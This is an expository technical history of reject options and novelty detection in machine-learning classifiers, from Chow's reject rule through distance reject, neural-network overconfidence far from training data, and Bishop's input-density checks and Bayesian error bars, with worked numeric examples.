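Chow wrote the threshold as 1 − t, where t = (R − C)/(E − C) is the cost of a rejection on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for an error. If an error costs ten dollars, a clerk's inspection of a rejected character costs one dollar and a correct answer costs nothing, then t is 0.1 and the machine should reject whenever m is below 0.9. With two classes, m is never below one half, so the machine should never reject if t is above one half. When some errors are worse than others, the machine compares the expected cost of every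 possible answer. Chow's example was that reading a four as an asterisk might do less harm than reading it as a nine.

In the 1970 paper he worked through the case of two equally common classes with Gaussian densities and the same standard deviation. Suppose healthy bearings give readings with a mean of 0, worn bearings give readings with a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The rule rejects readings that lie within

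ln(1/t − 1) / 4

of the midpoint, where the 4 is the distance between the means. For t = 0.1 this is 0.55, so the machine rejects readings between 1.45 and 2.55. It rejects 6.8% of all readings, and errors fall from 2.3% to 0.5%. Out of 1,000 readings, the clerk receives 68, of which the machine would have labelled about 51 correctly and 17 wrongly.

Chow proved that no other rule has a lower error rate for the same rejection rate. He also found that an engineer can calculate the error rate without knowing the correct label of any input. When the engineer lowers t slightly, the machine rejects a few more inputs, and it would have misclassified a fraction t of them. Counting the rejections at each value of t and adding up these errors gives the error rate.

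Both results assume that the machine has the true posterior probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the posteriors contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Both results also assume that every input belongs to one of the known classes. If some do not, the error rate the engineer calculates can be very low even though the machine mislabels every unfamiliar input it accepts.

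### Inputs far from every class

In the bearing example, the odds of worn against healthy at a reading x are e^(4(x − 2)). At a reading of 4, typical of a worn bearing, the posterior for "worn" is 0.9997. A reading of 20 is sixteen standard deviations above the worn average and might come from a loose sensor or a cracked shaft. Its posterior for "worn" is about 5 × 10⁻³² below one, so Chow's rule accepts it with more confidence than a typical worn reading, and the confidence keeps increasing as the reading rises.

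With two or more variables, the rule does reject some distant inputs, because the band of rejected inputs between two classes extends indefinitely. Whether it rejects a particular distant input depends on the direction in which that input lies from the classes.

Chow's proofs leave out such inputs. In both papers he assumed that the input density was above zero everywhere, and removed from the problem any region where it was zero. The 1957 paper also describes a machine that makes no errors when printing defects are limited in size. The machine accepts a signal only if exactly one character could have produced it. As written, this rule would also reject a signal that no character could have produced, but Chow discussed only signals that more than one character could have produced.

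This was a reasonable restriction for a cheque reader, since nearly everything in the numeral field is a numeral. Chow's model of costs has remained standard, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) builds on it. Researchers later used the largest output of a deep network, the maximum softmax probability, as a novelty score, which is a much more demanding use of the same quantity.

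### The typicality index and distance reject

Medical diagnosis made the restriction harder to accept, because a patient may have a disease that is not on the doctor's list. In 1977 John Aitchison, J. D. F. Habbema and J. W. Kay paired the posterior probabilities with an index of how typical a patient is of each disease. One form of the typicality index is the share of a class that has a lower density, under that class's own distribution, than the new case. It is near one for a case at the centre of the class and near zero for one far outside. (Some authors report one minus this figure and call it atypicality.)

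For a Gaussian class, the index is the probability that a member's Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of the new case. Here it is next to the posterior and the input density for three bearing readings:

| Reading | Largest posterior | Input density | Typicality, healthy | Typicality, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.00006 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

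Unlike the posteriors, the typicality values do not have to add up to one, and for a reading of 20 all of them can be close to zero.

The index is more practical than a raw density because it is a probability and, unlike a density, does not change when an engineer switches from millimetres to centimetres. If a doctor flags patients whose typicality for a disease is below 0.05, the doctor will flag 5% of the patients who do have it.

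That figure is correct only if the class density is correct. Aitchison and his co-authors compared a method that treats the estimated mean and covariance as exact with one that allows for their uncertainty. The two methods give very different results in small samples. For example, a class might be known from ten cases with two measurements each, and a new case might have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 15 from the estimated mean. Treating the estimates as exact gives the new case a typicality of about 0.06%. Allowing for their uncertainty, with the same F distribution that Hotelling's test uses, raises it to 2.5%.

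Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson took a more direct approach in *A statistical decision rule with incomplete knowledge about classes* (1993). They kept Chow's rule, which they called ambiguity reject, and added a distance reject for inputs whose density is too low. In *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (1999), Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier apply the distance reject when p(x), summed over the known classes, is below a threshold C that the engineer sets. For the bearings, a threshold of 0.01 rejects readings below −2.45 and above 6.45. This rejects the reading of 20, but also 0.7% of ordinary readings.

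Because the sum weights each class by how common it is, distance reject can wrongly reject members of a rare class as novel. If only one bearing in a hundred is worn, the density at 4 falls to about 0.004, and the same threshold rejects a typical worn reading. The typicality index would not reject it, since it compares the reading only with those from other worn bearings.

Setting the threshold C also implies an assumption about how common novel inputs are and how they are distributed. Boatas and colleagues show that, within a region of volume V, rejecting inputs whose density is below C is equivalent to adding a class to Bayes' rule with a uniform density over the region and a prior probability of C/(1/V + C). If bearing readings can span a range of 100 units, a threshold of 0.01 assumes that half of all readings are novel. An engineer who expected one novelty in a thousand, spread evenly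 over that range, would set the threshold near 0.00001 and reject only readings below about −4.4 or above 8.4.

They applied the method to catalytic converters at the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën. North American law had required cars to monitor their own converters since 1994, and Europe was about to follow. Ageing a converter on a test bench was expensive, so the team had data from only two, a new one and one worn to the legal emission limit. They computed four features from the signals of the engine control unit and the oxygen sensors, and estimated the two densities with Parzen windows. The monitor rejected a reading as ambiguous if neither class had a posterior above 0.7, and as distant if the density was below 0.02.

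Most converters on the road would fall between the two samples, where there was no data. Rejecting by distance alone would flag them without indicating whether they were still legal. The team knew that a partly worn converter was still good and that one beyond the worn sample was worse, so they marked out a region for each and gave it a uniform density. They acknowledged that the uniform shape was wrong, and they had not yet measured false-alarm rates on the road. The example shows a density threshold in a realistic design but gives little evidence of how well the threshold works.

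### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

An ambiguous input resembles training examples from more than one class, while an unfamiliar input resembles none of them. The bearing reading of 2 is ambiguous because its posterior is one half, but it is familiar. Its density is about a quarter of the density at 0, and the engineer has seen many readings like it. More training data of the same kind would not help classify it, because healthy and worn bearings both produce that reading. A second measurement might help, and Chow expected rejected characters to be rescanned or sent to a human inspector.

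A second reading of 20 from the same bearing would not help the engineer choose a class. The right class may be missing from the list, so someone has to find what caused the reading. Boatas and colleagues mention that an engineer can collect distance-rejected inputs, check whether they form clusters, and train the classifier on any new class that emerges.

An input can also be both ambiguous and novel. If a classifier has to decide whether the two-state machine is idling or running, a reading of 5 gives each state a posterior of one half, the same as the ambiguous bearing reading. But its density is about 0.0000015, against 0.2 at the centre of either state. Chow's rule rejects the reading as ambiguous between the two states and sends it for another look. Because the machine may be in neither state, the engineer should check the density before interpreting the posterior.

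## Why a trained network gives no warning, and the first remedies, 1976–1993

A neural network classifier approximates the posterior probabilities of the classes and usually does not compute the density of the inputs. By the early 1990s, engineers were trying such networks on handwritten digits, chemical processes and self-driving vehicles, where an input unlike the training data was likely to appear eventually. Some researchers worked out why the outputs would not reveal such an input, and others designed networks that could flag it.

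### A correct posterior far from the data

The smallest possible network has a single unit. It multiplies the input x by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the sum, a, through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−a)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, showed that this unit can give the exact posterior when two classes have Gaussian densities with the same variance σ². If the classes are equally common and have means μ₁ and μ₂, Bayes' rule gives

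P(second class | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), with a = (μ₂ − μ₁)x/σ² − (μ₂² − μ₁²)/(2σ²).

With means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1, a is 2x − 2.

| Reading x | a | Posterior, second class | Input density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.9999992 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 38 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷² |

At a reading of 20, the posterior is so close to 1 that standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. As in the bearing example, the posterior is correct for the two known classes but can't show that a reading belongs to neither.

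It also depends on details that are hard to learn from data. Suppose the first class has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. At a reading of 4, the posterior for the second class falls only from 0.998 to 0.977. At a reading of 20, it falls from almost 1 to about 10⁻¹⁰, because the wider first class now has the higher density there. A perfect classifier would therefore be practically certain that a reading of 20 belonged to the second class if the standard deviation were 1, and to the first if it were 1.2. With twenty examples of the first class, an engineer could easily mistake one standard deviation for the other.

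### Decision regions that extend to infinity

The standard network of the period was the multilayer perceptron, which passes the inputs through one or more hidden layers of sigmoid units to one output per class. Each unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. Far from the boundary, the unit's output is close to 1 on one side and close to 0 on the other.

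Two crossing lines divide a plane into four wedges, each extending to infinity. Enclosing an area takes at least three lines. Gori and Scarselli (1998), in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, proved more generally that a network with no more hidden units than inputs always has open decision regions, so it cannot enclose a cluster of training examples.

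Suppose a network with one hidden layer and one output accepts an input when the output exceeds a threshold. Some hidden units raise the output and others lower it. When there are no more hidden units than input variables, there is always a direction in which no raising unit becomes less active and no lowering unit becomes more active. Moving an accepted input in that direction can't reduce the output, so the network accepts every input along the way, however distant.

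*An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Vasconcelos, 1995) describes a digit reader with 384 inputs, one per pixel, and 80 hidden units. The pixel values could therefore change in at least 304 independent directions without affecting any hidden unit.

A network with more hidden units can form closed regions, but ordinary training does not favor them. Backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. A boundary between two classes reduces that error, but adding one around the outside of both does not.

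Vasconcelos demonstrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. After training a network on them, he tested it on a large grid of points and counted an answer only if the winning output exceeded the other by at least 0.65. The network rejected points between the clusters and accepted most of the others, including those at the far edges of the grid. A test with nine clusters produced the same pattern. When he surrounded the two clusters with extra points and trained the network to reject those extra points, it formed closed regions.

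Gori and Scarselli proved that checking whether a particular network has closed regions is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large network. They concluded that multilayer perceptrons are unsuitable for tasks that require reliable rejection, especially verification tasks such as checking a signature or a banknote. On his research page, Scarselli points out that nobody could collect every possible image that is not a five-euro note.

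The theorem does not show how often open regions cause errors, because that depends on the inputs the network receives. A closed region can also be far larger than the cluster inside it, so closing the regions would not by itself make a network safe.

### Confidence far from the data in ReLU networks

Sigmoid hidden units level off, so a network of these units usually approaches a fixed answer as an input moves away from the training data, and its confidence in that answer is not necessarily high. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks become almost completely confident far from the data in nearly every direction.

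The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and that within each region every output is a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying an input by a growing factor eventually moves it into a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, every output changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising output and the others grows without limit.

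The softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities by raising e to the power of each output and dividing by the sum of these powers. If there are two classes whose outputs start equal, and one output gains 0.1 more than the other for each unit of distance, the gap after 100 units is 10. The leading class then has a probability of 0.99995, which approaches one as the distance increases.

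The proof requires that no two outputs have the same slope in the final region, and Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the network becomes confident.

Images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore tested four image classifiers on random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the confidence reached 99.9%. They always succeeded, and the median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the values back into the valid range, more than 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. The networks were thus confidently wrong about valid images too, although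 the researchers had constructed these images for the purpose.

### Subtracting what the stored patterns can reproduce

In 1976, a decade before backpropagation became popular, the Finnish researchers Teuvo Kohonen and Erkki Oja described one of the earliest neural networks designed to respond to novelty. Their novelty filter finds the weighted sum of stored patterns closest to a new input and outputs the difference between the two. They designed it as a network with feedback, whose connections adapt while a pattern is present until the output fades.

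Suppose a machine has three sensors and the filter has stored the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In both patterns, the first two sensors agree. For a new reading of (2, 0, 5), the closest combination is one times the first pattern plus five times the second, or (1, 1, 5). The filter outputs the remainder, (1, −1, 0), which shows that the first two sensors disagree. The remainder's length, here about 1.4, can serve as a novelty score.

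The novelty filter's output is related to the Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to directions in which normal data vary little. The filter ignores every direction in which the stored patterns vary at all and counts only the rest. A reading of (200, 200, 5) therefore gives an output of zero, although its first two values are 200 times larger than any stored value. The set of inputs that the filter treats as familiar also extends to infinity.

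Storing more patterns makes the filter less sensitive. Real measurements contain noise, so each new pattern usually adds a direction that the earlier ones did not cover. Once a filter with 384 inputs has stored 384 such patterns, it can reproduce any input exactly, so its output is always zero. The user has to keep a smaller number of typical directions instead.

Later work made similar use of the reconstruction error of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) used the accuracy of the reconstruction to judge how far to trust networks trained for autonomous driving.

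### The vigilance test

Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 to explain how a brain could keep learning without losing what it had already learned. In 1987 he and Gail Carpenter published ART 1, a version for binary inputs. The network sorts unlabeled inputs into categories and checks each new input for novelty before learning from it. *Towards a Multipurpose Neural Network Approach to Novelty Detection* (Haggett, 2008) includes ART among the neural network approaches to novelty detection.

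The network first selects the category whose stored pattern seems to fit best. It then calculates

match = (features present in both the input and the stored pattern) / (features present in the input)

and compares the result with a number called the vigilance, which the user sets between 0 and 1. If an image has ten black pixels and the stored pattern contains eight of them, the match is 0.8. With a vigilance of 0.7, the network accepts the image and reduces the stored pattern to the pixels the two have in common. With a vigilance of 0.9, it rejects that category and tries the next best. If every category fails, the network starts a new one, and the user can treat this as a novelty alarm.

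Unlike a multilayer perceptron, the network can reject every existing category. But the match score is the share of the input that the stored pattern covers, so even a small fragment can match perfectly. An image with a single black pixel scores 1 if the stored pattern includes that pixel. The vigilance is a threshold on similarity and has no direct connection to a false-alarm rate. The result also depends on the order of the inputs, because the stored patterns shrink as the network learns.

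### Radial basis units and the Validity Index network

A radial basis function (RBF) network replaces the flat boundaries of the hidden layer with units that respond only near a particular point. The output of unit h is

a_h = exp(−‖x − x_h‖² / σ_h²),

where x_h is its centre and σ_h its width. The formula is the same Gaussian bump as in a kernel density estimate, except that each bump covers a cluster of training points. Vasconcelos cites a 1991 comparison on handwritten characters by Lee, in which RBF and nearest-neighbour classifiers readily rejected random shapes that a multilayer perceptron accepted with high confidence.

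Hein and colleagues later proved that an RBF classifier's probabilities become nearly equal far from the training data, so with ten classes each approaches 10%. This avoids false confidence, but an input midway between several known classes can produce similar probabilities. Separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones also requires a measure of the training data's density near the input.

Mark Kramer, James Leonard and Lyle Ungar added a warning in their Validity Index network, published in 1992. They give the details in a patent first filed in 1991, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, where they first reject some simpler checks, including separate limits on each variable and the Mahalanobis distance. A convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the training points, can include large empty areas.

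Their method begins with an ordinary RBF network. A clustering algorithm places the centres, the distances to neighbouring centres determine the widths, and linear regression sets the output weights. The engineer then calculates a local density ρ_h for each hidden unit. This is the sum of the unit's responses to all the training points, divided by the number of training points and by the volume of the bump. For a new input, the network reports

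ρ(x) = Σ a_h ρ_h / (Σ a_h + 1 − max a_h).

Suppose two units have centres at 0 and 2, widths of 1 and local densities of 0.2. At x = 0, the largest response is 1, the last two terms in the denominator cancel, and the result is 0.2. At x = 5, the responses are almost zero, the denominator is about 1, and the result is 0.000025. Without the last two terms, the formula would be a weighted average of the two local densities, so it would give 0.2 at any distance.

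The network also outputs a confidence interval for each prediction, based on its errors on nearby training points when those points were left out of training. Because the interval is a plain weighted average of the values for each unit, it approaches the nearest unit's value far from the data and can stay narrow there. The user needs the density to know whether the interval is reliable. A network with M predictions therefore has M additional outputs for the intervals and one for the density.

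In one test, Kramer and colleagues trained the network on noisy samples of a function between −1 and 1. They set the threshold at the lowest density at any training point, and the network flagged inputs below −1.1 or above 0.99. A simpler rule flagged an input if no unit's response exceeded 0.5, which put the limits at −1.27 and 1.09. When they made the noise increase with x, the confidence interval widened, but the density looked much the same because it depends only on the inputs.

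They also applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor and an artificial fault diagnosis problem. In the fault diagnosis problem, the shape of the accepted region depended on the number of hidden units, much as a kernel estimate depends on the kernel's width. These demonstrations show that the method works when the designers know where the data came from, but they don't establish how often it would give false alarms in a real plant.

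### Training a digit reader on rubbish

Another remedy keeps the multilayer perceptron and adds training examples that it should reject. Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann proposed this in 1989, after using a procedure called inversion to find inputs that their networks would accept. They froze the weights of a trained network, started from an arbitrary image, and adjusted its pixels until the network gave the output for a chosen class. Vasconcelos repeated the procedure with digits and obtained badly deformed patterns that the network accepted as the numerals 0 to 9.

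In 1992, Frank Smieja and Heinz Mühlenbein proposed the same remedy and illustrated the problem with a "dog-paw test", in which a dog puts its paw on the writing pad of an unattended digit reader. The reader should reject the mark, but nobody can tell from its accuracy on digits whether it will.

The designer can train the network to reject by adding an extra output for "none of these" or by training all the existing outputs to stay low for the added examples. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988) reported that their zip-code reader rejected a small percentage of images as unclassifiable. In *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, Bromley and Denker (1993) used added examples to improve the rejection of images that were not digits.

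Vasconcelos measured the effect using random patterns as the rubbish. He trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on 2,000 other digits and on 7,800 letters, which were absent from the training data. A network accepted an image only if its highest output exceeded every other output by a set margin.

| Required lead | Digits rejected, ordinary training | Letters rejected, ordinary training | Digits rejected, with random patterns | Letters rejected, with random patterns |
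|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5.3% | 17% | 7.1% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 25% | 9.5% | 36% |
| 0.45 | 16.6% | 46% | 18.4% | 56% |
| 0.65 | 25.4% | 64% | 19.9% | 60% |

He considered the results inconsistent because the added patterns helped at most settings and seemed to hurt at the strictest. However, the same lead produced different false-alarm rates in the two networks. Interpolating between his results allows a comparison at equal rates of digit rejection, where the added patterns raised the share of letters rejected by between zero and about seven percentage points. The gain was real but small, and the test was hard. In one run with ordinary training, the network accepted 288 of 300 examples of the letter O as zeros, an error no detector could be expected to avoid from shape alone.

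The small gain is unsurprising. Vasconcelos could surround two clusters with a ring of extra points in two dimensions, but there are about 10¹¹⁵ possible images of 384 black or white pixels, so random examples will almost never resemble a letter or a paw print.

Hein and colleagues tried a similar method on much larger networks, using noise images for half of each training batch. For a network that classified small photographs into ten classes, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value, with no change in accuracy. Confidence on pictures of house numbers also fell, from 80% to 33%. On photographs from a different set of a hundred classes, it only went from 76.4% to 76.1%. (Outlier exposure, a similar method that other researchers proposed at about the same time, uses real images instead of noise.)

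The improvement was fragile even near the noise images. Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to these images that increased the network's confidence, and raised the average to 98.5%. They then trained another network on the highest-confidence image they could find near each noise image, and the same kind of search raised its confidence to only 11.2%. But that network still reached 99.9% confidence when they multiplied the pixel values of random noise by a large enough factor. The median factor was 45, compared with 8 after ordinary training.

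## Input density and error bars as measures of a network's reliability, 1993–1995

Another remedy, unlike adding rubbish to the training set, leaves the network unchanged and checks its inputs with a second model. Christopher Bishop, then at AEA Technology in Harwell, proposed this in *Neural network validation* (1993). Engineers found it hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and he considered this a key limit on industrial applications. Inputs that differ significantly from the training data were an important potential source of error, so he investigated how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the output. A journal version, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, followed in 1994.

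### Squared error and the density of inputs

Bishop's argument is easiest to follow for a network that predicts a quantity, such as a flow rate, rather than a class. Training minimises the average squared difference between the output y(x) and the correct value, or target, t. Targets usually contain noise, so the same input can have different targets. Let m(x) be the average target for the input x, and σ²(x) the variance of the targets around that average.

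In his textbook, *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995), Bishop works out what happens as the training set grows without limit. The average over examples becomes an average over the whole distribution of inputs and targets:

E = ∫∫ (y(x) − t)² p(t | x) p(x) dt dx.

(He includes a factor of one half, which makes no difference here.) The difference y(x) − t is the sum of y(x) − m(x), which is the network's own error, and m(x) − t, which is noise. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. At any fixed x, the network's error is a constant and the noise averages to zero, so the cross term disappears. That leaves

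E = ∫ (y(x) − m(x))² p(x) dx + ∫ σ²(x) p(x) dx.

The weights do not affect the second integral. The first is zero when the output equals the average target at every input that can occur. A real network comes close to this only if it has enough training data and hidden units and the training algorithm finds a good minimum.

The factor p(x) in the first integral weights each error by the density of its input. Suppose a machine runs normally about 99% of the time, spends 1% of the time starting up, and makes an emergency stop in one reading out of a million. An error of 0.1 in normal running, an error of 1 during start-up and an error of 100 during an emergency stop each add about 0.01 to E. Training therefore hardly constrains the output during emergency stops. A training set of 10,000 readings would probably contain no emergency stops, in which case training would not constrain the output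 there at all.

The joint density of an input x and its target t is p(t | x) p(x), so the log-likelihood of the training data is a sum of terms ln p(t | x) plus a sum of terms ln p(x). The second sum does not depend on the network's weights, so Bishop drops it from the error function. His novelty check estimates p(x) separately, using a kernel density estimate on the training inputs. The check needs no targets, and an engineer can add it to a finished network if the training inputs are still available.

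A network can, but need not, make large errors where the input density is low. For example, if the true relation is a straight line and the network has learned that line, its predictions will stay accurate far outside the training data.

A network can also make large errors where the input density is high. Bishop's textbook discusses inverse problems, in which one input can have several correct answers. For instance, a robot arm may reach the same point with its elbow at +60 degrees or at −60 degrees. If both occur equally often in training, the squared error is smallest for an output of 0, which straightens the arm and misses the point. This can happen where the data are densest, so the problem would show up in the variance of the targets, σ²(x), but not in p(x).

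### A constant density for novel inputs

A density estimate ranks inputs by novelty, but the engineer still has to choose a threshold. Bishop's approach was to treat novel inputs as a second class with its own density, q(x), and its own prior probability, P. Bayes' rule then gives

P(novel | x) = q(x)P / (q(x)P + p(x)(1 − P)),

which exceeds one half when

p(x) < q(x)P / (1 − P).

q(x) is unknown, but if it is constant, the right-hand side is a single number and the rule reduces to a threshold on p(x). Boatas and colleagues later used the same equivalence for their catalytic converters.

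Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One input in a hundred is novel, and novel inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50. The constant density is 0.01, and the threshold is 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0001. The Gaussian density falls to that value at −4.07 and 4.07, so the detector flags inputs outside that range.

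| Share of novel inputs | Range of novel inputs | Threshold on p(x) | Flag inputs beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −50 to 50 | 0.0011 | 3.43 |
| 1 in 100 | −50 to 50 | 0.00010 | 4.07 |
| 1 in 100 | −100 to 100 | 0.00005 | 4.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −50 to 50 | 0.00001 | 4.60 |

Doubling the range halves the threshold but moves the cut by only 0.17, because a Gaussian density falls steeply that far from the mean. A mistake about the normal inputs has a larger effect. With the cut at 4.07, the false-alarm rate is about one in 21,000. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the rate is about one in 1,400, or fifteen times as high.

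The assumed range matters more when there are many variables. With twelve independent Gaussian variables, 99.9% of normal inputs lie within a distance of 5.7 from the centre. If one input in a hundred is novel, the detector flags inputs beyond a distance of 6.5 when each variable of a novel input can range over 10 units, but only those beyond 9.9 when each can range over 100. With the wider range, it would therefore accept an input at a distance of 8, although only about four normal inputs in a billion lie that far out. The wider range spreads the novel inputs over a volume 10¹² times larger, so their density at any point is lower by the same factor.

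A constant density does not stay constant under a nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms. Suppose the natural logarithm of a pressure reading follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the logarithmic scale, readings of 0.1 and 10 are equally far from the mean and have the same density. On the original scale, the density at 10 is a hundred times lower than at 0.1, so a threshold between these two densities would flag 10 as novel but not 0.1. Thresholding the density of pressures therefore makes a different assumption about novel inputs than thresholding the density of their logarithms.

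*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result behind Bishop's rule. For any false-alarm rate, the score with the highest detection rate is the ratio q(x)/p(x), which follows from a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A threshold on p(x) alone is optimal when q(x) is constant on the engineer's chosen scale. Researchers later found cases where density scores failed badly on images.

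### Oil, water and gas in a pipeline

Bishop demonstrated his procedure on the task of monitoring pipelines that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas. The aim was to measure the mixture without putting an instrument into the flow, using dual-energy gamma densitometry. A source on one side of the pipe sends gamma rays of two energies to a detector on the other. Oil, water and gas absorb the two energies to different degrees, so the two readings, together with the known width of the pipe, give the length of the beam's path through each substance.

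Those lengths don't determine how much of each substance the pipe contains. Suppose half the path of a vertical beam through the centre lies in gas. The gas fills 50% of the pipe if it forms a layer above the liquid, but only 25% if it forms a round core inside a ring of liquid, because the core has half the pipe's diameter and therefore a quarter of its area.

Several beams together provide information about the arrangement. But according to *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks*, the wide variety of possible arrangements complicates the calculation, and multiphase flow is very difficult to model. Bishop's chapter *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) presents learning from labelled examples as an alternative when modelling from first principles is difficult or impossible. The project also produced a set of simulated measurements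 that became a standard test for other methods. The set has twelve inputs, from six beams at two energies each, and covers layered flow, ring-shaped flow and a uniform mixture.

From the central beam alone, a network trained only on layered flow would predict 50% gas for a gas core when the correct figure was 25%. The reading would be identical for both flows, so no novelty score based on that beam could separate them. A horizontal beam near the top of the pipe would pass only through gas in the layered flow and only through liquid in the flow with a gas core. With both beams, the combination of readings could have a low density even if each reading alone was ordinary.

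The mathematical argument gives a general reason to distrust a network where the input density p(x) is small. A demonstration on one application cannot show how quickly errors grow as density falls in other applications, because that depends on how the network extrapolates, which p(x) does not measure.

### Error bars from uncertain weights

Bayesian error bars depend on the network as well as on the training inputs. David MacKay developed them for neural networks in 1992. In a 1995 paper on dependable systems, Bishop listed both his own density check and these error bars, the latter as a way to deal with uncertainty in the network's parameters.

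Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data to give a posterior distribution, under which many different sets of weights may remain plausible. The more their outputs differ for a given input, the wider the error bar. One would expect the outputs to differ more away from the training data, in which case the error bar would reveal novel inputs without a separate density model.

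In 1995, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, examined that expectation mathematically. They concentrated on models that are linear in their weights:

y(x) = Σ wⱼ φⱼ(x).

The basis functions φⱼ are fixed functions of the input, such as the bumps of a radial basis function network whose centres and widths no longer change. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the variance of a prediction is

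φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x) + σ², with A = A₀ + (1/σ²) Σ φ(xₙ) φ(xₙ)ᵀ.

Here φ(x) is the list of basis function values at x, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which the model assumes is the same everywhere. The matrix A₀ comes from the prior, and every training input xₙ adds one term to the sum. The first part of the variance comes from uncertainty about the weights, and extra training inputs can reduce it but never increase it. For a multilayer network, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights replace φ(x), and the result is approximate.

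The targets do not appear in the formula, so weight uncertainty depends on where the training inputs were, not on how well the model fitted the targets there. A poor fit can widen the error bar only by raising the estimate of σ². An unsuitable model adds a third kind of error, which Williams and colleagues mention in a footnote and set aside.

### When error bars follow the density

The connection with density is clearest when the basis functions are bins, each equal to 1 inside its own interval and 0 outside. The prediction in a bin is then close to the average target of the training points that fell into it. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, a bin with n training points has a weight variance of 1/(1 + n/σ²). These are the results for a noise variance of 0.01:

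| Training points in the bin | Variance from the weights | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

When a bin contains more than a few points, the variance from the weights is almost exactly σ²/n, the variance of an average of n noisy measurements. The number of points in a bin is roughly the total number N times the density times the width of the bin, so the variance is inversely proportional to the input density. Bishop had conjectured a relationship of this kind in 1994.

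For smoother basis functions, Williams and colleagues derived the approximation

σ² / (N p(x) V(x)),

where V(x) takes the place of the width of the bin. Any prediction of such a model is a weighted sum of the training targets, and V(x) measures the size of the region from which most of the weight comes.

They tested the approximation on 1,000 inputs from a density with two peaks, using models with a constant and 16 basis functions, which were Gaussian bumps, sigmoids or polynomials. They also trained a small multilayer perceptron on 200 points. In all four cases, a plot of one divided by the weight variance closely resembled the density. The agreement was best where the data were dense. In sparse regions, the predictions depended on targets from a wide range of inputs, and the points with the largest weights were in the dense regions, so the assumptions behind the approximation no longer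 held.

This limits the result's value for novelty detection, which depends on the sparse regions. Where the approximation holds, the weight variance is also very small. Williams and colleagues proved that its average over the training points is at most the noise variance, σ², times the number of weights divided by the number of points. With 17 weights and 1,000 points, that is 1.7% of the noise variance. An operator who saw only the total error bar would hardly notice a change in density from one well-covered region to another.

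### Narrow error bars away from the data

In the table of bins, a single training point reduces the standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.14, and 99 more reduce it only to 0.10. Williams and colleagues saw a danger in this when nearly all the training data lie in one region and a single point lies far away. The estimate of σ² then comes mostly from the dense region, and if that estimate is small, the error bar at the lone point will also be small, making the model highly confident where it has seen only one example.

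A density estimate can lead to the opposite decision. With 10,000 training readings and a Gaussian bump of width 1 on each, the density at an isolated training reading is about 0.00004. This is below the earlier threshold of 0.0001, so Bishop's detector would flag the same reading if it occurred again. Flagging it seems safer, because the prediction there depends on one noisy target.

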